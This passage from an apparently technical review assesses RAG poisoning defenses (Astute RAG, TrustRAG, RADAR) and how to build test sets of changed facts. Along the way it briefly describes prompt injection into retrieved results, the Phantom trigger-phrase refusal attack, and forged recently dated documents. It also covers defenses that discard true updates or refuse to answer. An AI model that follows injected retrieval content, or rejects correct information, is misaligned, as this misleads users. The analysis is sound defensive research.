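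The BioASQ results also hint that Astute RAG sometimes overrules good documents. Retrieval helped Claude most on this set, raising its accuracy by 7.6 points, but Astute RAG's advantage over plain RAG was smallest there, at 2.1 points compared with 7.8 on NQ. The same was true of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-Large. However, the advantage might also have been small because there were fewer cases in which the model's memory could make up for a bad retrieval. The PopQA results don't fit the overruling explanation well, since retrieval raised Claude's accuracy by 6.2 points there and Astute RAG added another 8.4.

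Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by retrieval precision, the share of the ten passages that contained the correct answer. Astute RAG did better than the other methods at every level, and they stress that it didn't lose accuracy when retrieval was good. For most of the strongest models, conflicts were most common when only one passage in ten contained the answer, as with a single report about Northfield's new chief executive among nine older pages. But Wang and colleagues don't break down these results by whether memory or the documents were right, so they can't show how often the system rejected a lone correct passage.

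Their two remaining tests add little on this point. On ASQA, which requires long answers, they report an overall improvement. On RGB, they gave Claude five unhelpful passages per question. Plain RAG fell more than 50 points below Claude's accuracy without documents, while Astute RAG nearly matched it. This shows only that Astute RAG can use what the model already knows when every passage is unhelpful.

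### One model, two very different scores on NQ

Mistral-Nemo appears in both papers. Without documents, it answered 70.0% of the NQ questions correctly in Zhou and colleagues' test and 29.8% in Wang and colleagues'. The margins of error are about nine and five points, so chance can't explain the 40-point gap.

The prompt for answering from memory is also an unlikely cause, because plain RAG's accuracy differs by about 30 points between the papers, at 69% in one and 39.3% in the other. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, scored only 47.1% from memory in Wang and colleagues' test. The difference more likely comes from the questions or from how the papers scored the answers.

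Question selection may explain part of the 40-point difference. If Zhou and colleagues used the PoisonedRAG target questions, their questions all have a specific factual answer. But Wang and colleagues also used questions with short answers, so question selection alone seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The scoring may differ more. Wang and colleagues had the model put its exact answer between two markers and counted that text as correct if it contained an answer listed in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues report "response accuracy" without stating a matching rule. If they searched the whole reply for the correct answer, as Zou and colleagues did for the attacker's answer, a long reply would have had more chances to match.

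Searching the whole reply can also give wrong results when the listed answer is very short. One of the NQ questions that Zou and colleagues list is whether all private schools in America have uniforms. If the listed answer is "no", a simple search will find it in the word "know" in "I don't know" and count the refusal as correct.

The papers don't give enough detail to settle the matter, but running one scoring program on both sets of replies would. Until someone does, the lower bound is valid only if p and A come from the same questions and the same scoring rule. Combining Wang and colleagues' 29.8% with TrustRAG's 69% would raise Mistral-Nemo's bound on NQ from zero to a meaningless 56%.

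### Do the papers test only static facts that the model already knows?

Both papers test only static questions, because the material is old. A critic might go further and say that the model's prior already agrees with the documents on these questions.

None of the questions in TrustRAG's three collections can be an update question, because no document in them can describe something that happened after the models' training data ended. The collections come from datasets published by 2019. In the San Jose Sharks example, one of the genuine documents describes a goal song as current in 2016. All the models in the main tests date from 2024, and even the older GPT-4 had training data up to April 2023, as Zou and colleagues note.

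If anything, the models were trained on more recent facts than the documents contain. Another of Zou and colleagues' target questions is when the iPhone SE came out. The original went on sale in 2016, but Apple released new versions in 2020 and 2022. A recent model might well answer 2022, and a test with the older answer would mark it wrong. An unknown share of the priors marked wrong in these tables could be more up to date than the answer key.

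Wang and colleagues searched the live web, so some of their passages could be newer than the models' training data. But the answer keys appear to come from the original question sets, for which they cite publications from 2015 to 2023. If a fact changed after a model's training ended and Google returned a page reporting the change, the key would still contain the old answer. A system would then lose a point for correctly following the new page and gain one for wrongly rejecting it.

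The claim that the models' prior knowledge agrees with the correct answers is partly right for TrustRAG. Without retrieval, the three models could already answer between 70% and 80% of the questions in NQ and MS-MARCO, but only 38% to 64% of those in HotpotQA. Zhou and colleagues' appendix also reports two tests on more natural data. One uses RedditQA, which consists of Reddit posts with factual errors, so a system scores better if it distrusts the documents. TrustRAG raised accuracy there from 27.3% to 72.2%.

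The other, RAMDocs, is a benchmark from Wang, Prasad and colleagues' work on conflicting evidence, and it is a real exception. Accuracy on it was 5.8% without retrieval and 32.6% with plain RAG. With Llama 3.3 70B, TrustRAG reached 39.6% and Astute RAG 31.8%. If the 5.8% is also for Llama, which the table doesn't show, TrustRAG correctly answered at least 36% of the questions the model got wrong without retrieval.

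So TrustRAG can beat plain RAG on questions that the model can rarely answer from memory. But RAMDocs mixes ambiguous questions with misinformation and irrelevant documents, and TrustRAG may have gained accuracy on the misinformation while losing correct answers elsewhere. A model can also fail an ambiguous question from memory by giving only one of several valid answers, in which case its memory is incomplete but doesn't contradict the documents.

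In the Astute RAG evaluation, Claude's prior failed on 45.5% of the questions overall and on 70% of those from PopQA, so the claim that the prior always agrees is wrong there. In the conflict results, Astute RAG usually accepted the correction when the documents had one. But Wang and colleagues chose PopQA and BioASQ to cover obscure and specialized facts, and a model is more likely to have no answer to an obscure question than to be confident of an outdated answer.

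Both groups could replace most of these bounds with measurements by publishing, for each question, the model's answer from memory, the answer from plain RAG and the answer from the defended system. Anyone could then count the cases where the documents were right and memory was wrong, and check how many of those the defended system got wrong. Measuring the loss on update questions would also require new data, with documents and an answer key that are both more recent than the model's training.

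## What later tests of the same defenses found

Four groups have since tested Astute RAG on questions where the model read no planted documents. Three of them built rival methods, and the fourth built a benchmark that also covers TrustRAG. The results range from small gains in accuracy to losses of more than 40 points, though the largest losses are probably due in part to how the tests were run.

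### A loss of 40 points on old and new questions

The largest drop appears in *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that compares its own defense, also called RADAR, with Astute RAG and other methods. With DeepSeek as the language model, ten retrieved documents per question and no attack, accuracy on RealTimeQA, a news quiz, fell from 75.0% under plain RAG to 35.0% under Astute RAG. It fell from 70.2% to 27.4% on NQ and from 76.2% to 45.2% on TriviaQA. With 50 documents, Astute RAG did slightly better, at 41.0%, 32.8% and 46.8%, while plain RAG hardly changed.

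These are enormous losses. On NQ, Astute RAG must have lost at least 61% of the answers that plain RAG got right.

Rejecting new facts can't by itself explain Astute RAG's accuracy drop on RealTimeQA. The drop was slightly larger on NQ, whose questions are old, and the original Astute RAG paper reported a gain on NQ.

Relying too much on the model's memory doesn't explain Astute RAG's low accuracy well either. In tests by Astute RAG's developers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on TriviaQA and 47% on NQ from memory alone. Chen and colleagues don't report DeepSeek's accuracy without documents, and the questions and scoring differ, but a model of similar strength should score well above Astute RAG's 45% and 27%. In their tests, Astute RAG seems to have been less accurate than DeepSeek would have been using either the documents or its memory alone.

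### Refusals, scoring and re-implemented baselines

In one test, Chen and colleagues put a prompt injection, text telling the model what to output, at the top of the retrieved results for RealTimeQA. Astute RAG gave the right answer on 25% of the questions and the attacker's answer on 1%, so about 74% of its replies were neither. Under plain RAG, only about 1% were neither. On NQ, Astute RAG scored 31.2% with a false document in tenth place and 27.4% with no attack. That difference may be chance, but it suggests that most of the errors had little to do with the documents' content.

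Many of those replies could be refusals, if Astute RAG's final answer repeated the "I don't know" that its first prompt allows. Others could be correct answers that the scoring missed, because a program designed for short replies might not pick out the final choice from among Astute RAG's candidate answers and confidence scores. Chen and colleagues matched replies to the correct answer for the date in question, but they don't describe the matching rule, the prompts they gave Astute RAG or how often it refused.

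Their biography test fits both explanations. Here the model writes a short life of a person, and DeepSeek grades the text against Wikipedia. Astute RAG scored 87.8 for accuracy and plain RAG 77.2. The same defense with the same model thus went from last of six methods on the short-answer sets to first on a task with no short answer to match. (Biographies also suit a method that adds memory, since the model may have read the person's Wikipedia page in training.)

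A more general problem is that Chen and colleagues were running a competitor's method, which researchers have much less reason to tune than their own. Poor tuning needn't involve bad faith, because a prompt that works with Claude may work badly with DeepSeek. One safeguard is to first reproduce a score from the original paper, using the same model and questions. Chen and colleagues report no such check, so their short-answer results are weak evidence about Astute RAG as its developers built it.

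### Smaller losses with smaller models

A year earlier, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) had tested Astute RAG with three other models. The paper's own rival defense, also called ReliabilityRAG, keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another and breaks ties in favor of documents that the search engine ranked higher. The table gives accuracy under plain RAG and then under Astute RAG, with ten documents and no attack.

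| Model | Tested by | RealTimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chen and colleagues | 75.0% → 35.0% | 70.2% → 27.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Shen and colleagues | 64% → 43% | 56.2% → 56.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Shen and colleagues | 64% → 66% | 58.4% → 62.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Shen and colleagues | 77% → 60% | 66.6% → 59.0% |

The last three rows look much less like a malfunction. Mistral-7B lost 21 points on the news quiz and none on NQ, as we would expect if Astute RAG were rejecting news. GPT-4o-mini also lost more on the quiz than on NQ, but the quiz has only 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Llama gained on both.

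The documents made the task hard. On average, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the documents for a quiz question and 31% of those for an NQ question. So typically two or three documents out of ten supported the right answer, much like the version of the Northfield example with three reports. But plain RAG with GPT-4o-mini still reached 77% on the quiz using the same documents.

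Two details make even the Mistral result hard to interpret. The quiz's latest public questions date from about 2023, so some models may have learned the answers in training. Also, the question-answering prompt that Shen and colleagues publish includes an instruction to use the context "and not prior knowledge". They don't say whether they also used this prompt for Astute RAG. If they did, the instruction ruled out the comparison Astute RAG depends on.

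Their grading model, GPT-4o, marked each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A count of refusals should therefore exist, but the tables show only accuracy. Chen and colleagues later used the same four datasets, numbers of documents and attack positions, so if they also reused code, a flaw in it could have affected both sets of results.

### TrustRAG on nearly clean retrievals

Neither group tested TrustRAG, but Zhang and colleagues did in their 2025 benchmark. One of their attacks, Phantom, plants passages meant to make the system refuse any question that contains a certain trigger phrase. On NQ, none of the planted passages reached the top five results, so the model read only genuine documents and the scores measure how each system performs without poisoned input. With GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG scored 99%, Astute RAG 95% and TrustRAG 82%.

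Since plain RAG missed only one question in 100, these averages almost settle the number of lost answers. TrustRAG lost 17 or 18, and Astute RAG four or five. (Each figure is an average of five runs, so the counts are approximate.)

TrustRAG also seems to have lost accuracy by giving wrong answers rather than by refusing to answer. The Phantom attack is meant to cause a refusal, so a refusal would normally count as a successful attack, and the attack success rate against TrustRAG was zero. RobustRAG scored 84% in the same test, and the attack success rate against it was 14%, so most of its losses probably were refusals.

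This contrasts with TrustRAG's own evaluation, where Zhou and colleagues found a gain of eight points on NQ with GPT-4o. But plain RAG's 99% in the benchmark is far above its usual score on NQ, so the questions or the scoring were probably easier than usual. When plain RAG is nearly perfect, a defense can barely raise accuracy but can still lower it. NQ's questions are also old, so outdated memory is an unlikely cause of the loss. The clustering filter is a more likely cause, since it removes some genuine documents even when there is no attack.

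### When truthful documents disagree

Tests on ambiguous questions give more direct evidence that Astute RAG can discard correct answers. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is correct for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. AmbigDocs pairs such questions with truthful documents about different people or things that share a name. Wang and colleagues, who created RAMDocs but did not develop Astute RAG, ran Astute RAG on AmbigDocs and on FaithEval, where some documents are false and each question has one correct answer. They counted a reply as correct only if it gave every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones. The table again lists plain RAG first.

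| Model | AmbigDocs: all documents truthful | FaithEval: some documents false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% → 46.8% | 27.3% → 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% → 39.8% | 38.5% → 44.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% → 15.0% | 21.0% → 34.0% |

Astute RAG helped all three models when some documents were false. When all the documents were true, it clearly hurt two models, and the drop for Qwen could be chance. The FaithEval gains show that this version of Astute RAG worked, which is harder to believe of the version that scored 27.4% on NQ.

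The comparison on AmbigDocs still isn't quite fair to Astute RAG. Wang and colleagues adapted its last step to select all the correct answers instead of one. But their prompt for plain RAG includes a worked example, a question about Michael Jordan, in which the correct reply lists both birth years and ignores a false third one. Their published Astute RAG prompts contain no example, which may account for part of GPT-4o-mini's 36-point drop.

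Plain RAG can also miss a correct answer. A further test with Llama 3.3 70B used 200 questions with two correct answers each, keeping one document for the first answer and increasing the number for the second from one to three. No document was false or irrelevant. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell under both plain RAG and Astute RAG, by up to eight points for plain RAG. If only one document reports a change, the system could miss it in the same way.

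Ambiguity differs from change over time because both birth years stay correct, whereas a new chief executive replaces the old one. In both cases, though, a truthful document conflicts with other truthful documents, and a defense built to resolve conflicts may remove it.

### Questions whose answers change

Chen and colleagues also built a test of 500 questions whose answers can change over time, such as "Who is the President of the United States?", with correct answers for several years. For each year, they collected the top 50 Google results. The answer changes at least once for 77.8% of the questions, and it differs between neighboring years 68.3% of the time. Most of the published percentages are consistent with 1,563 question-year pairs, or about three years per question.

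Astute RAG has no means of carrying information from one year to the next, so Chen and colleagues supplied the history in two ways. In the first, each year's documents go in front of all the documents from earlier years. In the second, the system sees only the current documents, plus its own answer from the previous year. They gave plain RAG the same history. These are the results without an attack:

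| Model and history | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all earlier documents | 70.76% | 73.48% | 74.02% |
| DeepSeek, previous answer only | 70.70% | 64.17% | 74.02% |
| GPT-4o, history setting not stated | 56.05% | 58.93% | 61.29% |
| Grok-4-fast, history setting not stated | 44.21% | 25.27% | 56.68% |

With all the earlier documents, Astute RAG's lead of 2.7 points over plain RAG could be chance, but its deficit of 6.5 points in the second setting is probably real. Chen and colleagues suggest that a previous answer can mislead a model once it is no longer valid. That seems right for Astute RAG, which looks for agreement between sources and here receives the outdated answer as one more source. But plain RAG lost nothing when the previous answer was added, and InstructRAG, which has the model explain which documents are useful, rose from 73.41% to 83.10%, so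 these scores depend heavily on what the prompt's history includes.

DeepSeek's 40-point losses on the static sets also look stranger beside this table, where the same model with the same defense did better than plain RAG on questions whose answers change. One would expect the defense to reduce accuracy most on those questions.

The paper's most promising evidence that Astute RAG lowers accuracy on new facts comes from Grok-4-fast. Chen and colleagues published static results for this model only under prompt injection, so the fairest comparison is with another defense under the same attack. With one injected document in tenth place, Astute RAG scored 52.4% on NQ and 70.8% on TriviaQA, close to RobustRAG's 57.0% and 69.0%. On RealTimeQA, the news quiz, it scored 18.0% and RobustRAG 56.0%. Grok's losses were therefore concentrated on the news quiz and the changing questions, as they would be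 if the defense lowered accuracy on new facts. Refusals could also produce this pattern, if the model was less willing to answer questions about current events.

Even a clear loss on the 500 questions wouldn't measure the cost on update questions, because the model's memory is often newer than the documents, as with the iPhone SE question. The years in Chen and colleagues' examples fall between 2015 and 2021, and the questions don't mention the year. A system that reads pages from 2015 must answer that Barack Obama is president, although the model may well remember a later president.

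The answer key has problems too. For "Who won the FIFA Men's World Cup?" it lists Barcelona in 2015 and Real Madrid in 2016, but those clubs won the Club World Cup, a different competition. A model that answered from memory would name a national team, and the test would mark it wrong.

### How RADAR treats an old answer

RADAR doesn't consult the model's trained knowledge when it selects documents. The only memory it uses in that step is its own previous answer. It first has the language model answer the question from each document separately. A smaller model then scores how far each pair of answers agree (entailment) or conflict (contradiction), from 0 to 1. RADAR keeps the set of documents that minimizes

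E(y) = Σᵢ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σᵢ<ⱼ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here yᵢ is 1 if RADAR keeps document i and 0 if it drops it. Sᵢ is the penalty for dropping the document, which is high if the document ranks near the top and its answer agrees with many others. Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping the document, which is high if it contradicts well-supported answers. Mᵢⱼ is the agreement between documents i and j, and it is added to the total penalty when RADAR keeps one and drops the other. Minimizing the total penalty is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, the standard problem of splitting a network in two by cutting the links with the lowest total weight.

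The previous answer joins the network as one more node, the memory node. The cost of dropping it comes from Bayes' rule:

S_old = πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)]

The prior support π is the average agreement between that answer and the previous year's documents, and L is its average agreement with the new documents.

In the Northfield example, last year's documents might have supported Ruth Adler with π = 0.9. If seven of this year's ten documents name Daniel Vega and three still name Adler, L is about 0.3 and S_old is 0.27 / 0.34, or 0.79. If only one document still names Adler, L is 0.1 and S_old is 0.5. S_old stays above 0.5 as long as π + L is greater than 1. When an update spreads slowly, the old answer can therefore keep most of the weight even after most of the pages have changed.

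But this weight is only one part of the cut. Suppose that the agreement and contradiction scores are all 0 or 1. In the seven-to-three case, the Vega documents support one another and stay. Keeping an Adler document adds 1 to the cut's total weight, because the document contradicts the majority, while dropping it adds nothing. Keeping the previous answer, Adler, would add at least 3, because RADAR would also have to keep the three Adler documents or cut their links to that answer. Dropping the previous answer adds only 0.79, so RADAR drops it and correctly answers Vega.

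With three true reports and seven older pages, the same calculation discards all three reports. In this simplified case it keeps the answer that most documents support, and the old answer's weight matters mainly when few documents are informative. In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, for example, only one genuine document was informative for the 2016 football question. After an attacker planted a false document, RADAR filtered out the correct one and kept the previous year's answer.

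Without its memory node, RADAR scored 54.1% on the changing questions with no attack, almost 17 points below plain RAG. On the static sets with ten documents, RADAR had matched plain RAG on RealTimeQA and come within five points on NQ and TriviaQA. A filter based on agreement between documents may therefore lose much more clean accuracy when facts change, even if it never compares the documents with the model's prior. The inputs weren't identical, however, since plain RAG had some form of history.

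The memory node brought RADAR up to 74.0%, and Chen and colleagues credit most of that gain to the dynamic design. But the version with the node also uses a different final prompt, which includes an instruction not to question the selected answers "even if you believe it may be outdated". On a test where the model's knowledge is often newer than the documents, that instruction could account for part of the 20-point gain. Running the version without the node on the same prompt would separate the two effects.

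The newest model used to test Astute RAG or TrustRAG in these four papers is Grok-4-fast, released in 2025. On the same questions, Astute RAG gained three points with GPT-4o and lost 19 with Grok-4-fast, so neither result reliably predicts how it would perform with a current model.

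## Building test sets from facts that have changed

Measuring how often a defense rejects true news requires questions about facts that changed after the model's training data ended. Each question needs the old answer, the new answer, the date of the change, and a source for both answers. It also needs evidence that the model under test still gives the old answer, because the news can't contradict an answer the model never learned.

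### Choosing the facts

Changes of office are the simplest kind of changed fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) pairs former and current heads of state, chief executives and coaches. It includes a pair only if one term began as the other ended, which rules out vacancies, and only if the predecessor held the post long enough for training data to reflect it. Changes in the law require more care because some amendments only tidy the wording. For *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a language model checked that each amendment altered something substantive, such as a deadline or an amount, and then wrote a question about a case dated after the tested models' training cutoff.

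The most current collection, in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), has 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models they tested. The facts include drug labels, company revenues, deaths and athletes' transfers. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive on 1 March 2026. Walters and colleagues left out any change announced before 1 February, because a model can learn of a change before it happens. If Northfield had announced Daniel Vega's appointment months ahead, a model could name Vega even though Ruth Adler still ran the company when the model's training data ended.

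The test set also included about 120 facts that hadn't changed. If a defense loses as many answers on these as on the changed facts, novelty is probably not the cause.

The date of a change isn't enough to tell whether a particular model remembers the old fact. Walters and colleagues took 50 players who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked models whether each still played for the old club. Without documents, Google's Gemma 4 31B said yes for 25 players and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B for one. A defense that favors memory might therefore have many chances to reject a true update with Gemma but few with Qwen, even on the same facts.

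In *EvoWiki* (2024), Llama without documents correctly answered 7% of questions about changed facts and only 32% of questions about unchanged facts. Since it didn't know about two-thirds of the unchanged facts, it probably never knew many of the old answers to the changed ones either.

### Sorting questions by what the model remembers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put every question to the model without documents and save its answers.
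2. Compare those answers with the old and new ones, and sort the questions into four groups.
3. Run plain RAG and the defended system on the same questions with the same documents.
4. In each group, count the lost answers: questions that plain RAG answers correctly and the defended system answers wrongly or refuses.

For the Northfield question, the four groups would look like this:

| Group | Answer from memory | If the defense discards a true report about Vega |
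|---|---|---|
| Prior right | Daniel Vega | Memory can still supply the answer, so the error may not show |
| Prior outdated | Ruth Adler | Memory and any older pages both support the wrong answer |
| Prior wrong in another way | Someone who never ran Northfield | Memory contradicts the report, but genuine pages don't support memory |
| Prior absent | "I don't know" | Memory isn't the cause; clustering or older pages may be |

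If a defense loses 5% of the answers in the prior-absent group and 30% in the prior-outdated group, the prior probably accounts for much of the difference, though perhaps not all, because the two groups contain different questions.

The wording used in the first step can change which group a question falls into. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Most models that know about the reform still give the old answer when asked plainly, but give the new one if the question names the reform. The plain wording is better for testing a defense, because Astute RAG and TrustRAG have the model write from memory in response to the user's question, and a user who hasn't heard of a change won't mention it. It is better still for the tester to save the passage the defense has the model write, since the documents will have to contradict that passage.

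The answer format can also affect results. Walters and colleagues required most replies to end with a fixed line, usually with "cannot verify" as an option. In a check without search, adding this line lowered one model's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points. A test should therefore let the model say it doesn't know only if the defense's own prompt allows it, as the prompts for Astute RAG and TrustRAG do.

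### RealTimeQA and FreshQA

In *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) took about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from quizzes on news websites and ran a Google search for each. They didn't design the test set, on which Astute RAG lost 21 points with Mistral-7B, to record changes in facts. On the first year's 1,470 questions, GPT-3 chose the right option 44.9% of the time without the search results and 66.5% with them. When it had to write the answer itself, it scored 15.3% without them and 34.6% with them.

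These gains show that the documents helped, but not that they corrected an outdated memory. Questions in a quiz about last week's news are often about events that have no earlier answer, so many of them probably belong in the prior-absent group. About 12% don't require recent information. For instance, one question from the week that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer was about when the browser first came out. Without sorting the questions, nobody can tell how many of Mistral-7B's 21 points came from correcting outdated memory.

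FreshQA comes closer to what is needed. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) collected 600 questions in four equal groups: answers that never change, answers that change over several years, answers that change within a year, and questions with a false premise. Only the two groups with changing answers, 300 questions in all, can supply updates. The question writers recorded the year the answer last changed and a supporting web page, and Vu and colleagues added a date for the next review.

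FreshQA gives only the current answer, but its old answers can be recovered from the dated weekly versions linked on the project's page, FreshLLMs' *FreshQA*. Comparing two versions would show what changed and roughly when.

The original results also show why refusals need to be counted separately from outdated answers. In April 2023, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT refused 16%. Neither could score well without search, but GPT-4 would have given far fewer outdated answers for a defense to preserve.

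### HoH and its edited sentences

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A program found sentences that had changed, and a small language model filtered out edits that didn't alter a fact. A larger model then wrote a question for each remaining edit, with the current and outdated answers. The set has 96,124 questions, each with both versions of the sentence as evidence. It also includes a searchable collection of 219,463 current and old articles.

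The pairs let researchers add outdated text without changing anything else. Given one current passage and two that were merely on a similar subject, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of the questions correctly. When an outdated passage replaced one of those two, its accuracy fell to 81.1%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 89.4% to 66.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 77.2% to 54.5%. Accuracy fell even though the prompt gave the current date and each document's date, and told the models to prefer the most current information.

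Plain RAG can fail on a true update too. The order of the passages also has to stay fixed. With the same three kinds of passage, Qwen scored 41.4% when the newest came first and 63.9% when the oldest came first, so a defense that only reordered the passages could appear to gain or lose more than 20 percentage points.

HoH's current and outdated passages are versions of the same article, so TrustRAG's clustering filter might delete both. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that real outdated pages are more varied. To measure the effect of memory alone, a tester could keep HoH's questions and answers but take the current passage from another source.

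### A baseline from 317 reversals

A smaller set has more carefully documented changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) contains 317 cases in which official guidance or rules reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal example, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, a precedent under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each case has a question, an old and a new answer, and a short document for each answer, based on dated official sources.

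Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date document for each of the 87 medical questions. Four models answered all 87 correctly, and the other two answered 86 correctly. With the document, each model correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions it hadn't answered correctly from memory, for a total of 184 out of 186 across the six models.

Plain RAG fails on only two of the 186 cases, and a defense's loss is measured against that baseline. If a defended system corrected only 140, it would fail on 46, including at least 44 that plain RAG corrects.

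However, the baseline was measured under easy conditions. The model read a single document, with no older pages to contradict it, and the prompt told it to follow the document if that conflicted with its own knowledge. A defense usually replaces that prompt with its own, so some of the apparent loss in accuracy could come from removing the instruction. Also running plain RAG with a neutral prompt would show how much. A tester would also need to separate the outdated answers from the unclear ones, since the 186 cases include both.

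The baseline is lower in more realistic conditions. Walters and colleagues gave seven model setups the same ten search results for each fact and let them open the pages. Accuracy on plainly worded questions ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%. Those percentages exclude replies where the model declined to answer, but a count of lost answers has to include them. The safest baseline is therefore plain RAG's result on the same questions, with the same model and documents.

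### Outdated documents have to be in the test too

If every document in a test is a true update, a system can get a perfect score by always accepting what the documents say. Real collections also contain old pages, which may be less accurate than what a newer model learned in training.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this by counting how often one outdated document from their set made a model abandon an answer it had given correctly from memory. When the prompt told models to follow the document, this happened in 17% to 91% of cases across four models and four subjects. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still abandoned 30% of its correct answers to medical questions, and Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 37%. GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

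A defense that favors memory should help when the document is outdated and memory is right, and a fair test should give it credit. But averaging these questions with ones where the document is current and memory is wrong can hide the defense's cost. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly from memory. Suppose a test gives it the outdated document for those 64 and the current document for the other 23. By Ahmed and colleagues' figures, plain RAG with the instruction to follow documents would get six of the 64 and all 23 of the others right, scoring 29 out of 87, or 33%. A defense that ignored every document would get all 64 right and none of the 23, scoring 74%.

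The defense would more than double the average score while rejecting every true update in the test. Reporting the two results separately (64 of 64 and 0 of 23) makes this obvious. Ahmed and colleagues likewise recommend testing retrieval in both directions.

The test documents should carry the same kind of information about dates as the real collection. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old guidance with a question date either before or after the guidance lapsed. With dates alone, two models with at least 70 billion parameters changed to the new answer in six or seven of 50 cases. If the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, they did so in 47 to 50. Adding such statements to test documents would make a system look safer than it is, unless the real documents have them too.

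### TREKBENCH and the newest-document shortcut

A test with only current and outdated documents allows another shortcut, always picking the newest document. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that this would nearly always work on the two closest existing sets, including HoH. A defense built on that rule would pass an update test but still accept a forgery with a recent date, such as the invented news that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

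TREKBENCH consists of 144 questions from FreshQA and two harder sets. Thirteen models answered the FreshQA questions with and without live web search. GPT-5.4 answered 70 correctly from memory and 101 with search. A document could have corrected its memory on the other 74 questions it faced without search, but the published scores don't show how many of its wrong answers were outdated.

The second part replaces live search with fixed documents, so that a tester can vary what they contain. For GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy fell as the misleading documents became more varied:

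| Documents besides the correct ones | Accuracy | Accuracy with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | not reported |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus redated old claims and forgeries from suspicious web addresses | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| The same, with the addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% |

The filter is a separate step in which a reasoning model discards documents that seem irrelevant or unreliable. It raised accuracy by 14.5 points against forgeries with visible addresses, but lowered it by two or three points when all the misleading pages were naturally occurring. Those losses amount to three or four questions and could be chance. Still, this is the pattern to look for in a knowledge-consistency defense, and a test can detect it only if it includes both natural and forged documents.

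GPT-5.4-mini missed 29% of the questions even when it was given only the correct documents. One of the source sets, SealQA, contains questions that its writers refined until leading models failed. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses in reasoning, but a test of false rejections is easier to interpret if plain RAG answers nearly every question correctly.

### How new facts become known facts

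An update question stops being useful once a newer version of the model learns the answer. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo 2,208 questions from RealTimeQA and the news quizzes it draws on, dated June 2022 to September 2024, without any documents. The model did better on older questions, with a sharp drop in accuracy at around March 2023. Glockner and colleagues note that harder questions in later weeks could explain some of the difference, but they found the same decline over time in every model they tested.

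OpenAI had reported a training cutoff of December 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo, about nine months after the drop. A stated cutoff can also be too early. Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had seen some information from after their stated cutoffs. A tester can use the cutoff to find candidate questions, but can confirm them only by checking the model's answers from memory.

As a test set ages, a defense scores better on it without improving. Suppose plain RAG answers 100 update questions correctly, and a defense loses 60% of those where the model's memory is outdated. If the memory is outdated on 80 questions, the defense loses 48 answers and scores 52%. If retraining leaves the memory outdated on only 20, the same defense loses 12 and scores 88%. It would still lose 60% of the answers about facts that change after the retraining.

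The reversals set has already aged in this way for some models. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the 87 medical questions correctly from memory, which leaves at most four for measuring whether a defense rejects true corrections. FreshQA shows a similar trend. In 2023, GPT-4 scored at most 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts. By 2026, GPT-5.4 could answer 69% of the FreshQA questions in TREKBENCH from memory, although the two groups of questions aren't the same.

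Answer keys also go out of date. Hu and colleagues checked apparent failures by hand and found that 86% of the errors in the reference data arose because the answer had since changed or the cited page no longer supported it. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable share of the questions in five widely used factual benchmarks is out of date. An evaluation that uses an outdated key can give credit for false rejections, as might have happened in Astute RAG's evaluation.

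### Keeping a test set fresh and comparable

Replacing old questions solves the aging problem but makes scores from different months hard to compare, as Glockner and colleagues point out. Their solution is to invent the news events. For real facts, the usual solution is to publish dated releases and never alter them. Ahmed and colleagues do this, and plan to put any later reversals into new releases with a record of the changes.

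The documents need to be frozen as well. Kasai and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on the news quiz fell substantially when the search ran more than about a day after the questions came out. A defense tested on Monday and plain RAG tested on Thursday might therefore score differently only because the search results had changed. Walters and colleagues avoided this in their controlled runs by saving one set of results for each fact. They also published the program that collects the facts, so another group could rerun it with a later cutoff.

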